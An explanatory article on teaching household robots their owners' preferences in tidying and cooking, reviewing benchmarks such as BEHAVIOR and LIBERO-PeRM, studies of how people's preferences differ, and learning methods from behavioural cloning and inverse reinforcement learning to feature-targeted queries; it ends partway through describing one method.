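# Teaching household robots their owners' preferences in tidying and cooking

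## What a home robot can do before it meets its owner

Before selling a household robot, manufacturers train it to pick up and carry things, wipe, fold and stir, using chores common to most homes. This training doesn't cover how a particular owner likes those chores done, but roboticists have developed several ways for owners to teach the robot their preferences.

A robot can clear a breakfast table without knowing its owner's preferences, but the owner may not like the result. For example, a robot might clear two mugs, a plate and a newspaper from a table in each of two homes, putting the dishes in the dishwasher and the newspaper on the sideboard. Ana is pleased, but Tom is unhappy because he washes his hand-painted mug by hand and had left the newspaper open at an article he meant to finish. Someone watching would still agree that the robot had cleared Tom's table.

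Tom's wishes are a *preference*, meaning the way one person wants a chore done when several ways would complete it. Researchers can therefore measure both task success and preference satisfaction. Task success is the share of attempts in which the robot completes the chore in any of these ways. Preference satisfaction is how closely the completed attempts match what the owner wanted.

A robot's *policy* is the program that turns camera images and people's instructions into movements. In 2026 the policy is often a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a large neural network that takes instructions in words. Developers can train a policy on *demonstrations*, which are recordings of a person doing the chore by hand, by remote control or by guiding the robot's arm. They can also write a *reward function*, a formula that scores each outcome or movement, and train the robot to score as high as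 possible.

### How developers train general skills

*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical build. The policy is derived from π0.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA) that the company Physical Intelligence released in 2025. It combines a network that already handles images and text with a smaller one that produces movements. The training data are 20,000 demonstrations of 100 chores, about 1,950 hours in total, which people recorded by remotely controlling a simulated robot. At each training step, the software takes a moment from a recording and the 30 movement commands that follow, mixes random noise into those commands, and adjusts the network to predict the difference between the noise and the original commands. After about 200 million such examples, the network can use the current camera images to turn pure noise into a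 movement much like the ones people made in similar scenes.

Developers often split the work into pre-training on a broad pool of data and fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set closer to the job. Team Comet's *Openpi Comet* (2025) reports gains from scaling up both stages. The broad pool need not come from robots. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, pays people to film themselves at work, and its *Introducing Index* reports a total of more than 16 million videos. In an earlier project, described in *Project Go-Big*, Figure taught its robot to find its way around a home using only video that people recorded from their own viewpoint.

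Pooling has a consequence for Tom. Suppose household *h* supplies a share *w_h* of the recordings that resemble the present scene *o*, and people in that household make movement *a* with probability *p_h(a | o)*. The policy that fits the pool best is then

*p(a | o) = Σ_h w_h · p_h(a | o)*

If nine in ten households put every mug in the dishwasher, a perfectly trained policy will do so about nine times in ten in any kitchen where nothing visible shows the household's habit. Tom's household supplied none of the training recordings. More data from other people improves the policy's estimate of what people usually do, but gives no information about what Tom prefers.

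Some engineering choices push a robot further towards the usual way of doing a chore. Larchenko and colleagues label progress through a chore by aligning the steps of each demonstration with the chore's typical sequence and assigning extra steps to whichever step is under way. They leave the order open where demonstrators varied it, as in sorting. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a rival system that generates five candidate movements at a time. One of its methods averages the candidates and decides by majority vote whether the gripper opens or closes. This makes the robot steadier, but a habit that each candidate independently followed with probability 0.2 would win the vote only about 6% of the time.

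Fine-tuning can move a policy away from the average. He and colleagues froze a base policy trained on all 100 chores and added 17 small sets of extra weights, each for five or six chores. Together with some additional training data, this raised the share of fully completed attempts from 21.3% to 26.9%. Nothing in the method rules out specialising by household instead of by chore, but the examples would have to come from that household.

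### How researchers define a finished chore

To compare robots, researchers need to agree on when a chore is done. *BEHAVIOR* (2021), a benchmark from Fei-Fei Li's team at Stanford University, covers 100 household activities in simulation. It lists defining chores among the basic difficulties, because a chore "can differ by time, place, or person". In an example from Stanford HAI's *AI Experts Establish the “North Star” for Domestic Robotics Field* (2021), a robot cleaning a kitchen countertop needs, among much else, a way to detect and declare that the counter is clean. To define chores, *BEHAVIOR* uses a logical language, BDDL, for writing down the conditions at the start of a chore and those that must hold at the end.

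Li, Zhang and colleagues later enlarged the collection in *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024). They asked people "what do you want robots to do for you?" and used the answers to guide their choice of 1,000 activities, set in 50 scenes with more than 9,000 objects. Their simulator, OmniGibson, handles cloth and liquids as well as solid objects. The survey could not show how each respondent would like the chores done.

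Here is the breakfast table in a simplified version of that style (an invented example, not one of the benchmark's own listings):

```
(:init
    (ontop mug_1 table_1)
    (ontop mug_2 table_1)
    (ontop plate_1 table_1)
    (ontop newspaper_1 table_1))

(:goal
    (and
        (forall (?m - mug)
            (or (inside ?m dishwasher_1)
                (inside ?m sink_1)))
        (inside plate_1 dishwasher_1)
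        (ontop newspaper_1 sideboard_1)))
```

Words such as "ontop" and "inside" are predicates, statements the simulator can check as true or false. Written out for each mug, the goal has four conditions. Stanford ranks robots by Q-score, which the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* defines as the fraction of the goal the robot has met. If the goal allows alternatives, such as the sink or the dishwasher, the score uses the one the robot matched best. An attempt fully succeeds only if every condition holds.

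If the robot deals with the mugs and the plate but leaves the newspaper on the table, it scores 3/4, which is not a full success. Tom would much prefer this to the run with a perfect score, which loses his page. The score also doesn't reflect how an owner wants the mugs handled, since a painted mug earns full credit in either the dishwasher or the sink. The conditions describe only the state of the room, so a robot that clatters the plates at six in the morning scores as well as a quiet one.

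An author could write a goal for Tom in this language by removing the newspaper line and naming the sink as the place for one mug. But Stanford wants to use the benchmark to rank many teams against one another, so they all need the same definition of a finished task, and a sensible author picks one that most people would accept.

### Scores in the BEHAVIOR Challenge

Stanford runs a yearly competition on these chores. For 2026 the BEHAVIOR Challenge doubled the set to 100 chores in seven simulated homes and supplied the 20,000 demonstrations that Larchenko and colleagues used. He and colleagues, who came second, reproduce the official results from test scenes that the organisers kept hidden:

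| Team | Year and place | Chores | Q-score | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective | 2025, 1st | 50 | 0.260 | 12.4% |
| The North Star | 2026, 1st | 100 | 0.683 | 48.2% |
| IF1001 (He and colleagues) | 2026, 2nd | 100 | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| Cyber | 2026, 3rd | 100 | 0.596 | 39.6% |
| Anyverse | 2026, 4th | 100 | 0.498 | 32.0% |
| Autolab | 2026, 5th | 100 | 0.495 | 30.9% |
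| XYRobot | 2026, 6th | 100 | 0.484 | 28.9% |

The two years are not strictly comparable because half the 2026 chores were new, but the improvement is probably real. Robots had less time in 2026 (1.5 times the average human duration, down from twice), and He and colleagues measured a 38.1% full success rate for their own system on the 50 older chores alone.

The figures teams report themselves deserve more caution. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Anyverse Dynamics, reports a Q-score of 0.641 and 45.4% full success on the public test scenes. The official table lists a system of the same name, under Anyverse, at 0.498 and 32.0%. The organisers tested only the top few entries on hidden scenes, so Larchenko and colleagues' score of 0.446 for their ninth-placed entry also comes from their own evaluation.

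Larchenko and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, write short programs to move the robot through 14 chores that their VLA did badly. Its average Q-score on those chores was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the VLA. A typical attempt ran about 17 times slower than real time and cost tens of dollars in fees, so the method is currently too slow and expensive for clearing a table.

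Even the winner left more than half of its attempts unfinished, and this was in simulation. Skill also varies across chores. Larchenko and colleagues' VLA scored at least 0.75 on 13 of the 100 chores and zero on eight. An owner's preferences about how a chore is done matter only if the robot can complete it.

### Home robots in late 2026

Figure ran the largest trial in real homes to test Helix 2.5, a model it announced on 17 September 2026. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese report that closely follows Figure's post. The robot had to tidy a living room, fold towels and make a bed. Figure had fine-tuned the model for all three chores on recordings from other places, and collected no data in the 30 homes before the test. Its previous model had needed recordings from the place where it would work.

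Figure fixed the grading rules in advance, and Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) sets them out:

- For the living room, the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket, with at most a minute per toy.
- For each towel, it had three minutes to bring the four corners together to within about an inch.
- For the bed, the pillows and both corners of the duvet had to reach the top third of the mattress, with the fabric smooth.

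Attempts earned no partial credit, and an attempt counted as a failure if a person stepped in for safety. The robot completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to Леви's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. A policy that Figure trained on the same chore recordings but without the Index videos completed 9% according to most reports, and 8.3% according to Kommersant.

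Figure reported these numbers itself, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out that nobody has independently peer-reviewed them. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* calls 56% insufficient for everyday chores. The trial's design is still stricter than the usual demonstration video, and the comparison with the untreated policy is good evidence that training on other people's homes carries over to new ones. The trial was not designed to measure how well the robot follows a household's preferences. A family that rolls its towels, or keeps each child's toys apart, would be unhappy with many of the attempts that Figure graded as successes.

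Robots that people can buy or hire rely on human help. The company 1X takes pre-orders for its NEO robot at $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription, and promises basic autonomy. According to Market Business News, owners can book a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated chores.

Tau Robotics began sending humanoids to clean homes in San Francisco in late July 2026, at $30 an hour. Its chief executive, Alex Koch, told KTVU, in *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*, that a human operator and an AI system jointly control each robot. The company then had eight robots, mostly used for development. Visits cover vacuuming, wiping, emptying bins and clearing light clutter, and PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* adds that an adult must stay home throughout. Little had changed by 3 December, when Maxam (2026), in *San Francisco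 residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*, described a service for selected applicants, with a person operating each robot from a central location.

According to KTVU, Tau designs its robots to adapt to a client's space and preferences. But a trained person operates the robots and may be the one adapting, so the claim is weak evidence of what the policy can do alone. Tau trains its models on video from the visits, hoping to remove the operator later. Ken Goldberg, a robotics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told ABC News that the technology is not ready for complete cleaning jobs in real homes, according to HuffPost Greece's *Σαν Φρανσίσκο*.

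Sunday Robotics, another developer of home robots, attributes the difficulty to limited memory. Its research director, Alper Canberk, told the Florida station WFTV that many robots do well in places they have been before but struggle when the layout is new. He said current models have little effective memory, but a robot carrying a plate from the dining table has to keep track of where the dishwasher is after it leaves the camera's view. His team scanned more than 500 homes in 3D, collected over 10,000 hours of navigation data, and trained the robot with a map that stays available while it works. Canberk says this made the robot more coherent in unfamiliar homes, though WFTV reports no success rates or outside tests. A map like this would help the robot find Tom's dishwasher, but Tom would still have to teach it not to put the painted mug in.

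## Deciding which parts of a chore to adapt

Tom doesn't need to teach the robot to clear a table from scratch. He wants it to carry on as before, except with one mug and one newspaper. The first step in fitting a robot to a home is therefore to split each chore into separate choices and decide which of them need the owner's input. Five choices cover most of the ways in which owners differ:

- whether the robot should do the chore at all, and when
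- which objects it should leave alone
- the end state, meaning where things are and what condition they are in when the robot stops
- the means, such as tools, ingredients and the order of the steps
- the manner of moving, such as speed, smoothness and noise

Tom's answers for a kitchen counter and Ana's for an omelette might look like this:

| Choice | Tom: clearing the counter | Ana: making an omelette |
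|---|---|---|
| Whether the robot does it | Yes, but not while he is cooking | On weekdays; she cooks on Sundays |
| What it leaves alone | The open newspaper, a bowl of rising dough | Her good knife |
| End state | Painted mug in the sink, kettle left out | Soft in the middle, folded in half |
| Means | A damp cloth, no spray | Butter, with the cheese added late |
| Manner of moving | Slow near glasses | Quiet before seven |

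The choices depend on each other more in cooking than in tidying. Constant stirring breaks eggs into small curds, so an owner who describes the texture she wants has already ruled out some ways of moving the spatula. She can usually describe the end result and let the robot work out the rest.

*LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division in a simulated benchmark for personalised robots. A motion preference might keep the arm away from part of the table, and a skill preference might have the robot set a mug down with its handle facing outwards. A user profile, such as "prefers to protect table surfaces", would lead the robot to put the mug on a coaster. The benchmark has 37 preferences of these kinds. None of them changes the goal of the chore, so the benchmark doesn't cover an owner who would rather do it herself.

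Some chores leave more room for preference than others. *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (2025) identifies tidying, cleaning, packing and loading as the activities in *BEHAVIOR-1K* where people's preferences typically differ. Cooking probably belongs on that list too. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), annotators chose their own criteria for judging a robot. For a task with toast, they named speed, smoothness, cleanliness, plating quality and whether the robot had damaged the toast. For laying a table, they also judged how formal the result looked.

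### How much people differ

Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on end states in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*. They asked 63 people to drag household objects into place in pictures of a kitchen and a living room. Each person arranged one set of objects from scratch in each room and rearranged another, then rated the result and answered 12 questions about their reasons.

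To compare two people's arrangements, the researchers divided the number of object-and-place pairs both had chosen by the number of distinct pairs across both arrangements. Identical arrangements would score 1. The average was 0.27, with 0.33 for the kitchen and 0.22 for the living room. With ten objects to place, 0.27 means two people agreed on where to put about four.

The participants in two of the kitchens both put the cutlery in drawers, the kettle on the countertop, the spice jar in an upper cupboard and the surface cleaner in a lower cabinet. One of them kept apples, bananas and potatoes in the fridge, while the other put the fruit in a bowl on the kitchen island and the potatoes in a cabinet. They also disagreed about the crackers, the shopping bags and the tea towel.

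The questions covered four kinds of reason:

- practicality: the object fits naturally in that spot
- habit: the owner uses it often and wants it within reach
- semantic grouping: it belongs with other things for the same task
- common sense: most people would look for it there

People who gave more weight to practicality or grouping tended to be more satisfied with their arrangements. A one-standard-deviation rise in either rating was associated with about three times the odds of a higher satisfaction score, and the same rise for habit with nearly twice the odds. The link with common sense was weaker and could have been due to chance, though common sense overlaps with the other reasons and may be hard to separate from them. This is a mild reason not to rely on what most people would do.

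Fashae and colleagues also turned the reasons into a planner. It gives each possible arrangement *X* four scores between 0 and 1, one for each kind of reason, and looks for the arrangement with the highest total

*R(X) = w₁f₁(X) + w₂f₂(X) + w₃f₃(X) + w₄f₄(X)*

where the weights *w* come from one person's answers. In a test on four participants, the planner put between 40% and 90% of the objects where the person had put them. It did worst for someone who weighted all four reasons equally. The researchers didn't compare it with a planner that used the same weights for everyone, so it is hard to know how much the personal weights contributed.

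Because the participants were arranging someone else's rooms on a screen, some of the disagreement may be guesswork. One way to check is to see whether each person is consistent. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025), 72 people each arranged six sets of objects in the same pantry, fridge, cabinet, dresser or display shelf. In the fridge, real people were less consistent than invented characters who followed fixed rules. Many accepted several places for the same object. On identical shelves, people cared more about which objects stood together than about which shelf held them. If Tom's mugs are sometimes on the left shelf and sometimes on the right, the robot should learn to keep them together on either shelf.

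Hertel, Nguyen and Cabrera, at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, ran two studies, published in 2026, on how people prefer a robot to move. In the first, 10 people chose among a limited set of robot motions, which let the researchers check that the options made sense. In the second, 20 people used a graphical interface to explore different ways of doing several household tasks. Each participant demonstrated a task, such as putting dishes in a dishwasher, then steered the robot's version towards what they liked over several rounds. For the next task, such as closing the dishwasher, the robot started from the preference it had just learned.

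According to ELSP's news release, *Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for learning from demonstration*, people's preferences for how the robot moved, especially how smoothly, varied between tasks, and different people had different preferences for the same task. They also wanted the robot to move much more smoothly than they had moved in their own demonstrations. An owner's demonstration is therefore a poor guide to how she wants the robot to move, even if it shows the end state correctly. The study used one robot arm and short tasks, so it is weak evidence of how people want a humanoid to move around their kitchen.

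Some preferences about movement are widely shared. *The Influence of Demographic Variation on the Perception of Industrial Robot Movements* (2024) reports a web experiment with 930 people, who preferred smooth movements to nervous ones and side approaches to frontal ones. Most of these preferences held across age, gender, education and experience with robots. People split almost evenly between slow and fast movements. The robots were industrial, but the results suggest a manufacturer can ship a home robot with smooth motion as the default and let owners set the speed.

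### When the usual way works better

Personalising everything has drawbacks. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, point out that a single user gives little feedback, so a policy trained on it is unstable and sensitive to careless answers. A manufacturer with one policy per customer also has many more policies to check before release. But a single policy for everyone tends to neglect minority preferences, which is Tom's problem. The paper's compromise is to cluster people's preferences and learn a few representative reward functions.

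Another compromise is to personalise the robot's behaviour for only some objects. In *When to Personalize Household Object Search*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe PerSim, a system they built to predict which room a robot should search first for a missing object. They asked 200 adults where they kept 15 everyday objects and how fixed each object's place was, from 1 (random) to 5 (fixed). An object's average rating on this scale is its *rigidity*, ρ.

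PerSim makes two predictions for each object. The population prediction, *p_pop*, comes from where people in general keep it. The personal prediction, *p_pers*, comes from the resident's scores on a ten-question personality test. PerSim mixes them:

*p = α · p_pers + (1 − α) · p_pop*, with *α = (4.3 − ρ) / 0.5*, kept between 0 and 1

An object with a rigidity of 4.3 or more gets only the population prediction, and one at 3.8 or less gets only the personal one. At 4.1, the personal prediction has a weight of 0.4. Toothbrushes, dish soap, pillows and blankets turned out to be fixed. Mugs were in the middle, and chargers were among the objects that people move freely.

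| Rigidity | Right room, population prediction | Right room, personal prediction | Change in search cost with the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 78.4% | 78.0% | −3.7% |
| Middle | 52.1% | 54.3% | −6.4% |
| Low | 47.8% | 61.0% | −12.0% |

The last column compares the mixture with the population prediction alone. Search cost is the number of rooms the robot visits plus a penalty for useless checks inside the right room. Across all objects, the mixture reduced search cost by 7.8%. Using the personal prediction everywhere reduced it by 7.3%, so most of the reduction came from the personal prediction itself, and limiting where it was used added little.

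All the figures in the table come from simulated residents. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash on the survey answers and used it to generate two weeks of object movements for 16 personality profiles in five simulated homes. Because the model received the personality scores as input, the gain of 13 percentage points for low-rigidity objects shows that a predictor can recover a link between personality and placement that the simulation already contained. Real people rated the generated movements as fairly plausible, at 3.85 out of 5, but the study did not track objects in real homes or test a robot searching for them.

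The 200 participants also compared the personal and population predictions without knowing which was which. Leaving out ties, they preferred the personal one in 28.4% of comparisons for high-rigidity objects and 36.3% for low-rigidity ones. The difference supports the idea that personalising matters more for things people move around. But participants usually preferred the population prediction for both kinds of object, so on this evidence a manufacturer should not use people's personalities to guess where they keep things.

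Tom's robot can see where he keeps his mug, or he can tell it, and either is better evidence than a personality test. PerSim doesn't test personalising based on that evidence. Rigidity also misses a difference that matters to Tom, because two people can both answer 5 and each keep their keys in one fixed place, but not the same place. With a high average, the robot would go to the most common spot, even though the owner could have settled the question for years with one instruction.

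### What owners want to keep doing themselves

A robot can do a chore perfectly and still annoy an owner who wanted to do it herself. In *Older Adults' Task Preferences for Robot Assistance in the Home*, Ajaykumar and Huang (2023) interviewed older people and found that they wanted to stay in control and preferred physical help to company or care. Their personal limits and boundaries varied a lot.

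Patel and Chernova (2024), in *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback*, tried to predict such boundaries. They interviewed five people aged 65 to 85 about household tasks, covering 74 to 85 tasks with each person and 173 in all. For each task, the person said whether the robot should do it now, do it later, remind them to do it, or do nothing, and explained why. One was happy for the robot to mix cake batter because it could follow a recipe. Another was particular about cooking and wanted to do it themselves. Average agreement between pairs of people, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.23, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

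Writing a rule for every case would be hopeless, as the interviews produced about 76 rules for every 100 situations. Patel and Chernova's system, TAACo, looks for the reasons behind an owner's answers and applies them to new tasks. It works in three steps:

1. It describes a task by its action, the wider activity, the objects and the location.
2. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, scores how well each part fits concepts such as "fragile" or "mundane". Owners can add concepts of their own.
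3. A small neural network, trained only on that owner's answers, combines the scores with facts such as whether the owner is asleep or has guests, and picks one of the four responses.

The training also uses the owner's explanations, by penalising the network for relying on concepts they don't mention. Suppose Ana has told the robot not to cook pasta because she is particular about food, but likes it to clear the counter afterwards. The robot should then infer that it can prepare the ingredients for an omelette and leave the cooking to her.

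After 40 answers from an owner, TAACo chose the right response for 71% of new tasks. That was 16% better, in relative terms, than giving GPT-4 the same answers and asking it directly, and 54% better than a system of explicit rules. Without the owner's explanations, accuracy fell to 64%. Many of the mistakes came from GPT-4's scores. In one case, GPT-4 associated a pot with an open flame, so TAACo chose not to put the pots away. When the researchers corrected the scores using the owners' own explanations, accuracy rose to 89%. A current language model would probably avoid the mistake about the pot, but Ana would still have to tell it whether she counts whisking eggs as cooking.

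Patel and Chernova also sorted the mistakes by their effect on the owner. In 9% of cases, TAACo would have done something the owner wanted to do herself. More often, it would have wrongly done nothing, which leaves a chore undone but is easier to fix. The five people answered questions about imagined situations, so their boundaries may shift once they live with a robot.

### Which choices are worth teaching

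An owner should adapt a choice if people differ on it, if she is consistent about it herself, and if she would notice a mistake. A rough calculation puts the three tests together. Suppose a choice comes up *n* times a year. The default is wrong for this owner with probability *d*, and the robot is still wrong with probability *e* after she has taught it. If each mistake costs her *c* minutes of annoyance or extra work, and teaching takes *t* minutes, then teaching pays within a year when

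*n · c · (d − e) > t*

If nearly everyone agrees on a preference, such as keeping cutlery in drawers, *d* is small. If the owner is inconsistent, for example putting mugs sometimes on the left shelf and sometimes on the right, teaching hardly reduces the errors, so *e* stays close to *d*. If she would never notice the difference, *c* is zero. Tom may hate a noisy robot, but the noise doesn't bother him while he is at work.

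Suppose the robot clears the painted mug 300 times a year and always puts it in the dishwasher by default, but does so only 2% of the time after Tom teaches it not to. If Tom counts each mistake as five minutes lost, teaching saves him about 1,470 minutes a year, and the explanation takes perhaps one minute. Teaching the robot about the potatoes would save less time, because he can just take them out of the fridge.

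The calculation assumes that the owner can live with a few mistakes while the robot learns. One hot wash could ruin the paint on Tom's mug, so he should tell the robot about it before the first run. He can wait to tell it which shelf the crackers go on until it gets that wrong. If the robot cannot tell whether moving an unfamiliar object would do harm, it should leave the object where it is. In a shared kitchen, Tom should also check that Ana and anyone else who lives there agree with his instructions.

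## Showing the robot what to do

Once an owner knows what she wants the robot to do differently, she can show it. Ana might guide the robot's arm through folding an omelette, or put away her shopping in front of its cameras. The recording captures her movements and the result, but not her reasons. The robot can either copy what she did or infer what she wanted and plan its own way to achieve it.

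### Copying the movements or inferring the goal

Copying is known as *behavioural cloning*. Developers train a policy, π, to predict the person's movement *a* from the situation *s* and the instruction *ℓ*. In the version that Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, describe, training makes the average of this quantity as small as possible:

*‖π(s, ℓ) − a‖²*

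The error is the squared distance between the policy's movement and the person's. Minimizing it can go wrong when a person does the same thing in two ways. If Ana passes 10 cm to the left of the kettle half the time and 10 cm to the right otherwise, the prediction with the smallest average error goes through the kettle. Policies that turn random noise into movements, such as π0.5, can avoid this because they can produce either path.

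Newer policies still copy recorded demonstrations, and Peng and colleagues point out that copying does not reliably work for situations or instructions outside the recordings. It also reproduces the owner's clumsiness, which participants in Hertel and colleagues' study didn't want.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* works back from the demonstrations to a reward function that would explain them. The usual method assumes that people tend to choose better movements but don't always manage it. It gives each complete movement τ, from start to finish, the probability

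*p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Σ exp(R(τ′))*

where *R(τ)* is the movement's total reward and the sum covers every movement the person could have made. If Ana had three ways of carrying a full cup, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, she would choose them about 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. The software adjusts the reward function until the demonstrations she actually gave are as likely as possible.

The robot then looks for the movement with the highest reward, which may be better than any that Ana showed it. In a university lecture on the method, Martin says that it generalises better than cloning and that a reward function is a shorter description of behaviour. Both advantages depend on finding the right reward function.

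### Why many goals fit the same behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where they characterised all the reward functions that make an observed policy optimal. A reward function qualifies if, in every situation, the observed movement leads to at least as much total reward as any other would. Many functions usually qualify, and one that gives zero to everything always does, because it makes all behaviour equally good.

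Martin also notes that neither multiplying every reward by five nor *shaping* changes the best behaviour. Shaping can mean giving the robot a point for picking up a mug and taking the point back when it puts the mug down.

These changes don't matter to an owner, since the robot would do the same thing. The zero reward would be useless, but it predicts that Ana would move at random, so the probability formula makes it less likely when she is consistent. Her main difficulty is with reward functions that match in every situation she has shown the robot but differ in the ones it meets next.

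Suppose Ana puts two small mugs on the lower shelf and a large tin of soup on the upper one. The robot considers three rules: by kind (tea things low, food high), by frequency of use (everyday things low, the rest high) and by size (small things low, large things high).

| Object | By kind | By frequency of use | By size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two small mugs, used daily | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Large soup tin, rarely opened | Upper | Upper | Upper |
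| Large teapot, rarely used | Lower | Upper | Upper |
| Large cereal box, used daily | Upper | Lower | Upper |

All three rules predict the placements she made. If the robot starts with odds of one third for each rule, Bayes' rule gives

*P(by kind | placements) = (1 × 1/3) / (1 × 1/3 + 1 × 1/3 + 1 × 1/3) = 1/3*

and the same for the other two. Ana could put away the same three objects every day for a month without changing these odds.

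Two of the three rules would put the teapot on the upper shelf, but that isn't good evidence that Ana wants it there, because the count depends on which rules the programmer included. A fourth rule, with china low and metal high, would also fit her placements and would make the count a tie.

Showing the robot where the teapot goes would help much more than showing it the mugs again. If Ana puts the teapot on the lower shelf, only the rule by kind fits. Even if she breaks her own rule one time in ten, the probability of that rule rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1), or about 82%. If she puts the teapot on the upper shelf, showing the robot where the cereal box goes can distinguish the remaining two rules. A language model can suggest likely placement rules from a few examples, but several of them may still fit Ana's shelf.

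Cloning has the same weakness, even though it uses no explicit list of rules. A network trained on a few recordings can learn any pattern that happens to fit them, such as one based on the colour of the mugs. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) describes the equivalent problem in learned reward functions, which often rely on accidental patterns when demonstrations are scarce.

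### How well robots learn preferences from demonstrations

The October 2026 benchmark *LIBERO-PeRM* makes the robot's job easier by stating the preference in words. An instruction might name the chore and add "speed up", so the demonstrations only need to teach the policy how to act on those words. Li and colleagues divide the benchmark's 37 preferences into eight about motion, 14 about skill and 15 in user profiles. Examples include keeping away from the stove, picking up a mug by its handle and preferring dairy products.

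Combining these preferences with various chores and scenes, and adding versions with no preference, gives 312 simulated tasks. For each new skill, a person provided one demonstration, and planning software varied it to produce many more. The collection has about 40,800 recordings, and people checked a sample of them.

Li and colleagues report task success and preference satisfaction separately. For *N* attempts, the satisfaction score is

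*SA = (1/N) Σ success × d*

where *success* is 1 or 0 and *d* is a grade of 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1 for following the preference. A failed chore therefore scores zero even if the robot moved exactly as the owner wanted.

Six existing VLAs did badly without training on the preferences. The strongest, π0.5, completed 97.5% of the motion tasks and 100% of the skill tasks, but its satisfaction scores were only 24.4% and 25.0%. It would get those scores if every completed attempt earned a grade of 1/4, so they don't mean that it followed the preference a quarter of the time. On tasks with user profiles, which can change which object the robot should pick up, it completed only 19.1%.

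The researchers then fine-tuned π0.5 on the preference demonstrations. Overall satisfaction reached 82.5% in the layouts used for training, but only 28.4% in new layouts with the same chore and preference.

| Satisfaction score | Motion | Skill | User profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on preferences | 24.4% | 25.0% | 19.1% |
| After training, familiar layouts | 85.4% | 76.7% | 85.2% |
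| After training, unseen layouts | 43.4% | 26.9% | 20.6% |

Much of the drop came from failing the chore itself, as completion fell from 85.0% to 37.5%. Dividing satisfaction by completion gives an average grade for completed attempts of about 0.97 in familiar layouts and 0.76 in new ones. The policy had kept much of what it learned about the preferences but often couldn't do the chore after the furniture moved. An owner who rearranges her kitchen might have to teach the robot again.

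#### Which demonstrations helped most

Li and colleagues compared several ways of dividing 2,250 demonstrations. Spreading them over five layouts worked better than recording more in each of two. With three layouts, adding matched examples of the same chores without the preference also helped, probably because they make it easier for the policy to separate the preference from the chore. If Ana wants the robot to carry glasses slowly, she should also demonstrate carrying something at normal speed.

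Ordinary demonstrations also protect the robot's general skills. After fine-tuning first on general chores and then on preferences, π0.5 completed 52.3% of chores that came with no preference. Training on both sets together raised this to 91.0%. Joint training also helped when the instruction only hinted at the preference, such as by saying a mug was too hot to touch instead of asking the robot to use the handle. Satisfaction on such instructions was 70.1%, compared with 42.6% after training on preferences alone. But for motion preferences, completion fell from 90.0% to 66.9%.

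#### Combined and conflicting preferences

People often have more than one preference about a chore. When the policy had learned two preferences separately, it completed the chore and satisfied both in 25.0% of tests. Separating preferences it had learned together was harder. Li and colleagues trained the policy on some demonstrations that combined preferences A and B and others that showed only A, then asked it to follow only B. It completed 37.5% of the chores but never satisfied B.

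A person could work out B by comparing the two sets of demonstrations, so this failure differs from the one with Ana's shelf, where the necessary information was missing. For now, an owner with two preferences should probably demonstrate each one separately.

Li and colleagues also gave the policy conflicting preferences, and counted an attempt as satisfactory if it followed either one. Completion fell from 73.0% without the conflict to 66.0% with it, and satisfaction fell from 63.4% to 47.8%. The policy didn't clearly favor either preference. When a preference conflicted with the chore, the policy followed the chore in 33.3% of attempts and the preference in 29.2%. In the other 37.5% it followed neither, which is worse for an owner than a consistent choice. The benchmark doesn't test whether a robot notices a conflict or asks about it.

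The benchmark also includes only preferences that people can put into words and software can measure, so it leaves out unspoken habits and wishes that change over time. The software-generated demonstrations may be tidier than an owner's. Fifteen people rated the plausibility of the preferences at 8.35 out of 10 on average, but nobody tested the trained policies on a real robot or lived with a robot that used them. The results are good evidence that a policy can learn a stated preference from many examples, but they only weakly support the idea that Ana could teach it an unstated one with three.

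### Asking for demonstrations about one feature

An owner's demonstrations may be unclear because she had too much to think about. Suppose Ana carries a cup of coffee past her laptop several times. She always keeps the cup upright, but its distance from the laptop varies. She may not care about the distance, or she may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, developed a method called ASQ for this case. They describe each movement by features φ, such as its distance from the laptop, and give each feature a weight θ for how much the person cares and a second number β for how carefully she attended to it. The probability of a demonstration is then proportional to

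*exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))*

The two numbers always appear multiplied together. If Ana paid no attention to the laptop, β is zero and the demonstrations fit any value of θ. More demonstrations of the same kind would not help, so the robot asks for different ones:

1. It measures how much each feature varies across the first demonstrations.
2. It compares the variation with simulated movements that did or did not take that feature into account, and picks out the features the person probably neglected.
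3. It names them, for example by saying "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations.
4. It learns from both sets, trusting the new ones mainly on the named features and the old ones mainly on the rest.

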